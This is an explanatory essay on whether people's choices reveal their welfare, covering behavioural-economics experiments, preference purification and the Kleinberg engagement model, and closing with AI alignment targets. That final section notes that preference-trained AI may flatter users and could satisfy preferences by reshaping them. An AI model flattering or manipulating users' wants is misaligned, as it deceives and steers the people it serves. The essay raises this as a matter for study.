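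These findings refute the assumption that people always choose in proportion to how much they will enjoy each option. They don't show how often wanting and liking differ in ordinary life, where they usually go together. Lip-licking also measures an immediate reaction to a taste, which is a small part of what Ana gets from an evening with her friend.

### Paying people to leave social media

Social media provides a more everyday test. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then paid a random group $102 each to do it. Compared with a control group, these people gained about an hour a day, and their overall self-reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Several weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the app about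 22% less. A larger experiment around the 2020 US election, with about 35,000 users, found improvements of 0.06 standard deviations for leaving Facebook and 0.04 for leaving Instagram.

So people demanded substantial payment to give up something that, on average, seems to have made them feel slightly worse. This is evidence against using willingness to pay as a measure of happiness, but the effects are small, and knowing that they had quit may have influenced participants' answers. The original demand also may not have been a mistake, because those who left Facebook in 2018 knew less about the news, and someone might reasonably accept a slightly worse mood to stay informed.

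People may also stay because everyone else does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave together. Each student was better off staying than leaving alone. A choice shows at most that an option is better than the person's alternatives, which may all be poor.

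### Counting only clear choices

Economists who accept that choices can be a misleading measure of welfare have tried to improve the measure. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed counting one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They use the term *ancillary conditions* for features of the situation that may affect a choice but have no bearing on welfare. If a preference changes with these conditions, the rule does not rank the two options.

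*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a well-known experiment that illustrates the rule. Students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12. If one student had both valuations, the rule would imply that the mug is better for her than $3 and worse than $8, but not whether it is better or worse than $5.

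The rule also doesn't settle the choice that matters most to Ana. The present-biased Ana ranks studying first on Monday but last on Friday. If the day of choosing is an ancillary condition, the only ranking that holds on both days is seeing her friend above resting, so the rule implies only that she shouldn't stay in and rest.

Bernheim and Rangel would narrow the gap by discarding choices people make when they can't properly attend to or process information. In later work Bernheim calls a choice a mistake if it is based on a description of the options that conflicts with information the person has, and she would choose differently without that conflict. This would exclude a choice Ana made after misreading the exam timetable, but not her choice on Friday, because she knows exactly what she is giving up.

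### Purifying preferences

A bolder approach is to work out what people would have preferred if they had reasoned without error, which Hausman calls *preference purification*. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler relied on this idea in *Nudge* (2008), where they proposed making people better off "as judged by themselves". Their best-known example is a cafeteria director whose customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. They argue that since the director has to put something at the front, it may as well be what customers would choose with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control.

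Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker (2001) proposed a way to calculate purified preferences. Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about medical risks. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, then replaces the patient's decision weights with the true probabilities and removes the extra weight on losses. In Ana's case, prospect theory gives her 0.8 chance of passing a weight of only 0.61, so she rests if her friend is away. Replacing that weight with 0.8 would lead her to study instead. This is an improvement only if the low weight was an error, rather than a sign of how much she minds the risk of working for nothing.

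The philosopher Peter Railton proposed a version that doesn't depend on a particular list of errors. According to him, what is good for you is what a fully informed and rational version of you would want the actual you to want. This *ideal adviser* has to advise you rather than choose for herself. A fully informed Ana, for example, would already know everything in the exam and have no reason to study, but she could still advise the real Ana to study.

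Fumagalli collects several objections to theories that define your good by the wishes of an adviser with complete information. Don Loeb doubts that the wishes of someone so different from you could be relevant to your good. Connie Rosati points out that you might not recognise the adviser's judgement as having authority over you. David Sobel doubts that there is one fully informed point of view from which to compare lives. For example, it may be impossible to appreciate both a life of religious devotion and a life of cheerful indifference to religion from the inside at the same time. Alexander Sarch adds that if the adviser's information includes the truth about welfare, the theory no longer explains what welfare is.

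These objections are weaker against an adviser who knows only a few relevant facts. Fumagalli therefore defends informed preferences and rejects ideal ones. He accepts that people can be partly uninformed and inconsistent, and that how much they need to know depends on the choice.

### The missing inner chooser

Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an *inner rational agent*, who has consistent preferences but is trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology. Their argument runs as follows:

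1. Purified preferences are supposed to be the person's own judgements, not an outside standard of what is good for her.
2. They are also supposed to be consistent, and unaffected by details such as where the cake stands.
3. So the person must be capable of some way of reasoning that would produce such preferences if nothing interfered.
4. Nobody has described this reasoning, and psychology gives us no grounds for believing that it exists.

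To support the last step, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe takes the cream cake when it is at the front of the counter but not when it is at the back. They see no reason why SuperReasoner should be different, since seeing the cake first may make him feel more like eating it, and this isn't an error in reasoning. They accept that some choices are clear mistakes, such as paying more for electricity than a rival supplier charges for exactly the same supply. But in that case everyone agrees on a ranking by price that doesn't depend on the buyer's judgement, and no such ranking exists for apples and chocolate bars.

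Hausman replied that purifying preferences does not require assuming an inner agent. Suppose a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets every binge. We can conclude that she would prefer fruit if her preferences were consistent, without supposing that part of her has preferred fruit all along. Fumagalli similarly argues that informed preferences need only meet standards of information and consistency, however the person forms them. He also cites experiments in which people who had made circular choices were willing to revise them once they noticed.

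The reply shows that the inner agent is not needed, but, as with circular preferences, a person can become consistent in more than one way. The woman with the sugar habit could do so by caring less about her health, and the student by always valuing the mug at $3.12 or always at $7.12. The woman's regret is a good reason to side with her concern for health, but we have no comparable reason to favour either price for the mug. Fumagalli suggests reporting a range in such cases, which is sensible but brings us close to Bernheim and Rangel's rule again.

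Robert Sugden, who co-wrote the critique, thinks economists should stop asking which preferences are the real ones and instead value people's *opportunities*, the range of options open to them, whether or not they choose consistently. On this view, the cafeteria's customers are equally well served wherever the cake stands, provided they can also get fruit. The director therefore doesn't have to judge what is good for them, but the view doesn't help the director decide how to arrange the counter.

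Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, objects that Sugden can rank two sets of options only if one contains everything in the other and something more. Most policies add some options and remove others. For example, customers who opened the Philippine savings accounts that locked up their money gained a way to save but, once they had signed up, lost the option of spending the money early. Deciding whether the exchange was worthwhile seems to require asking what they cared about, which Sugden hoped to avoid.

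### When engagement rises and welfare falls

Companies that run online platforms face the cafeteria director's problem, but they have far more options and know much less about which are good for people. They can record every click but can't observe whether a user is better off. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows mathematically how a company in this position can fail its users even if it wants only to benefit them.

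Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two decision-makers. System 2 thinks ahead, while system 1 reacts to whatever is on the screen. Suppose Ana is watching short videos. While she still wants to watch, each video is worth v to her on average, and to watch it she gives up W, the value of what she could have done instead. After each video, she still wants more with probability q. Each video also has a probability p of appealing to system 1, in which case she watches the next one automatically. They call p *moreishness*.

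Ana enjoys an average of 1/(1 − q) videos and gains v − W from each. Then she overruns by an average of p/(1 − p) videos, which give her nothing and cost W each. Her expected session length and net benefit are therefore

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all. The table takes v as 2 and W as 1.

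| Videos on offer | q | p | Average session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 videos | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 videos | 4 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 videos | 0 |
| More lasting interest | 0.9 | 0 | 10 videos | 10 |

In the last two rows, Ana watches the same number of videos, but her benefit is 0 in one and 10 in the other. A company that sees only session length can't tell the two cases apart. If it can change only p, it maximises engagement at the point where her benefit is 0. Beyond that point she quits, so engagement rises steadily and then collapses.

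Moreishness isn't always bad. If more moreish videos are also more enjoyable, so that v is 2 + 0.8p, Ana's benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls, reaching 0 when p is about 0.9 and her sessions are longest. Kleinberg and colleagues compare platforms to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl because the guests keep emptying it. This is fine if the bowl contains salad, but guests who can't stop eating crisps may hope the host will take the bowl away.

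The model explains how engagement could mislead but doesn't measure how often it does. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones and system 1 as an obstacle, an assumption that Infante and colleagues dispute. It is plausible for someone who regrets an evening of watching, but less so for someone whose considered preference to watch less comes only from anxiety about wasting time. A company could ask users afterwards whether they were glad they had watched, but their answers would be subject to the faults that Kahneman found in memory.

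### Human reward as a target for AI

AI developers face the same question when they train a system to serve people by learning what those people value. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin asks whether the system should aim at people's reward functions. A person's reward function, in his sense, is her innate disposition to treat some things as good or bad when learning. Food and some kinds of social contact are innate rewards, whereas she learns to value books and particular friends. He proposes testing any such target by whether a life that scores highly on it is good for the person living it.

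There is some reason to think that what people find rewarding is also good for them. A high-reward life would contain plenty of food, little physical suffering and, if social rewards require real relationships, good company. It may also include knowledge and achievement, since Butlin cites research suggesting that people find progress in learning rewarding in itself.

He also gives three reasons for pessimism. If rewards are signals inside the brain, a life of brain stimulation would score very highly. If reward is the same as pleasure, so would a life in Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, an imagined device that gives people whatever experiences they like while they float in a tank. And people may have several learning systems with different reward functions, or none at all. The first seems the most serious, because Berridge's findings suggest that a brain signal can make someone pursue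 a thing without making it pleasant.

Most developers instead use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a system's answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this use of preferences in place of values to revealed preference theory in economics. It can fail here in the same ways as in economics. As *Positive Alignment* (2026) points out, users may prefer flattery to the truth, or a quick answer to understanding.

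Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target. They accept that learning a reward function works for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade price against comfort. It works badly for an assistant that helps someone over many years, because her preferences will change. If they change only because she learns more, the assistant can aim at what she would want if she were better informed. But they may also change because she takes up a new way of life or adapts to bad conditions, and then neither the old nor the new preferences are better informed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that an assistant can itself cause such changes. If success means satisfying the preferences people express, an assistant could succeed by teaching Ana to want whatever it offered.

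Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that developers already aim at something else. When raters compare two answers, they usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which they would enjoy more. The difference matters when answers conflict with other people's interests. For example, most users might enjoy a system that writes copyrighted stories but think that, all things considered, it shouldn't write them.

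They propose that a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard choices to her, give her values priority over her passing requests, and refuse to harm others. This better describes what people hope for from an assistant, but it doesn't solve the problem of purification. If Ana asks for help finding a bar on the night before her exam, the assistant still has to decide whether the request or her ambition to pass better represents her values. Unlike an economist who has only a record of her purchases, the assistant can at least ask her.

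*Position* (2026) shares the objection to preferences but rejects negotiation as the remedy. It argues that even coherent and locally accepted preferences often damage societies, and that a negotiation among people with harmful values may endorse those values. It proposes a fixed minimum standard that no preference can override, with room for disagreement above it. Such a standard could stop an assistant from helping someone who wants to hurt others. It would be less useful for deciding whether to give Ana the praise she would prefer or an honest opinion of her essay.
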